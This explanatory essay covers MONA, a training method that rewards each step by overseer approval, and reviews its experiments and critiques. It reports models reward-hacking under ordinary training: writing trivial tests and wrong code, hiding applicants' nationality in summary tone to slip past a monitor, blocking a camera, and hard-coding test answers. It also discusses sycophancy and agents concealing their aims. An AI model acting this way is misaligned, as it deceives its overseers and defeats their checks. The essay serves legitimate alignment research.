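Farquhar and colleagues tested nearly the same programming task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model was already well trained on such problems, so they told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered.

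After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, then an incorrect program that passed it. For sorting, it did exactly what the example describes. With MONA and the same rewards, the model earned less measured reward but did better on good tests the researchers had held back. The grader didn't penalise easy tests, so this result probably also depended on the model's tendency to write reasonable tests when it gained nothing from easy ones.

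In another task, the model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers had set up the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

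With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants, whom the invented data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and the switch made no difference.

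Penalising a model's visible reasoning can conceal a fault instead of removing it, but the penalty wasn't the cause here. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone of the summary.

In the last task, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for each box it pushed in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it never did so and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Even an agent that started out always blocking the camera stopped doing so when Farquhar and colleagues trained it with MONA.

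These results show that the method can work, but the researchers built the tasks to make exploits easy to find, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each. Another experiment tested whether agents would collude in auctions, but it was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion either.

### When approval depends on results

MONA can fail if an overseer who can't predict whether a step will help tries it and bases approval on the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan task by basing the approval for each summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made from it. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led that model to the profitable answer, so nationality affected the decisions again.

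They list six ways to decide on approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it will help if the agent continues | Rules out plans the overseer can't see the point of |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning the exploit |
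| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | Is the same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues think the second option will often be the right choice. But it is difficult in practice, because overseers learn from experience. An overseer who sees that gloomy summaries lead to profitable decisions may start to approve of gloomy summaries without knowing why they work. Outcomes would then still affect the reward, but more slowly.

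### The maxim in reverse

Approval is a solution hint because it relies on a forecast of what will help. Sutton and Barto advise designers not to build their beliefs about what works into the reward, since an agent may come to know more than its designer. Farquhar and colleagues also recognize that the agent may come to know more, but they want it to learn only the long-term plans that the designer's beliefs support. They accept the limits of the overseer's knowledge in order to keep oversight.

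MONA makes one of the usual problems with hints much smaller. An agent rewarded for each step towards a goal can learn to step back so that it can be rewarded for stepping forward again. MONA doesn't credit the step back with that later reward, so the agent walks straight to the goal.

But a mistaken hint can do more damage with MONA than in ordinary training. Suppose that taking a certain pawn lowers a chess program's average result by 0.5, but the overseer thinks it is a good move and gives it a reward of 0.3. Ordinary training would teach the program to decline the pawn, because 0.3 − 0.5 is less than zero. With MONA, only the 0.3 counts, so the program keeps taking the pawn no matter how many games it loses as a result.

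The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval exactly matches the return an expert could expect from the next situation, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action with the best prospects by that standard and the expert may not. If approval instead matches the expected return of the best possible policy, the agent does as well as possible. Real approval will be less accurate than either theorem assumes.

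### How much performance would this cost?

Top players at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects this kind of supervision to sacrifice much more than a few brilliant moves. In one of his examples, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature its factory tempers steel. The question may be vital, but an overseer who doesn't know the whole design can't distinguish it from thousands of similar but useless questions. An agent trained only on the overseer's verdict has no other reason to pick the useful one. Byrnes concludes that overseers might have to redo much of the project to judge its steps, and doubts that such an agent could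 get anything significant done.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah are more optimistic in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper. An agent can explain why a step is valuable, so the overseer doesn't have to think of it first. It can also use approved strategies at a speed and scale that people can't match. During training, overseers can spend thousands of hours researching what an action might lead to.

According to a reply below the post, overseers can also correct many of their own mistakes. If an overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be slow but still useful. This argument is convincing for a website, where a mistake shows at once, but less so for an aeroplane, where the wrong bolts may not fail for years.

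In early experiments on this difficulty, Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run he reports, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. We can't infer much from this about how imperfect approval affects performance, because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of exploits is also weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails at a task may not have learned enough to cheat at it.

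### Can an agent win approval it doesn't deserve?

Under MONA, an agent still has a reason to make its current step look better than it is. MONA does nothing to prevent sycophancy, for example, because a flattering reply can earn approval in a single step. Byrnes expects an agent's explanations to gradually become manipulative, and to become false where the overseer can't check them.

Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes discusses, replies that overselling a proposal isn't the kind of habit that would lead an AI system to escape human control. Byrnes accepts this and agrees that the method solves the narrow problem of training that rewards seizing power in the real world. An overseer is also probably easier to mislead about the result of several weeks' work than about one step.

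How well this reply works depends on the size of each step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. This exploit fits inside one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it, and only a penalty for long programs removed the agent's incentive to use it. Overseers therefore need steps that are small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

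Byrnes's larger doubt is about the aims an agent might acquire during training. To win approval, it has to predict what the overseer will think, and the overseer thinks about the future. An agent that developed its own preferences about the future might therefore pass every check, then act on those preferences when it got the chance. Training can't correct a plan like that if it succeeds the first time. The objection in *Reward Function Design* to any reward based on visible behaviour also applies to approval, because an overseer can approve only what the agent shows.

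Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA does not guarantee safety. It removes one incentive to plan exploits, but an agent could still acquire harmful aims in some other way. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer could also lead to an exploit by accident, although Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one.

### Which tasks suit each approach?

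The choice depends mainly on how well anyone can measure the outcome and how bad an unforeseen plan could be.

| Task | Measure of the outcome | Worst unforeseen plan | Better basis for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Exact | A strange but legal move | Outcome |
| Laying out a computer chip | Good, and available before manufacture | A wasted design | Outcome |
| Making money online | Exact for profit, poor for honesty | Fraud or extortion | Approved steps |
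| Advising on a thirty-year policy | Not available in time | Lasting harm to many people | Approved steps |

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for making money that discovers it can profit by sending ransomware. Their example shows why measuring an outcome precisely isn't enough to make rewarding it safe. Prendergast's work on pay similarly suggests that paying for results makes the best use of what a worker knows, but only while cheating is hard enough.

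When an outcome is hard to measure but a bad plan would do little harm, as with most creative writing, designers can try either approach and fix the problems they find. Farquhar and colleagues put most AI systems of early 2025 in this low-risk group and advised against using MONA on them. They preferred better monitoring, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The case for approval has since become stronger. An overseer would almost certainly have refused to approve the attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July 2026. But approval would have helped only if the overseer could recognise the early steps as part of an attack.

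Designers can also combine the approaches by crediting an action with the rewards from the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In the camera task, looking further ahead generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's judgements were unreliable, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed at all, but it still performed well without exploits at some look-ahead lengths. The range of safe lengths was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps. Outside an experiment, designers won't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so they have to set a cautious limit on how far the agent looks ahead.
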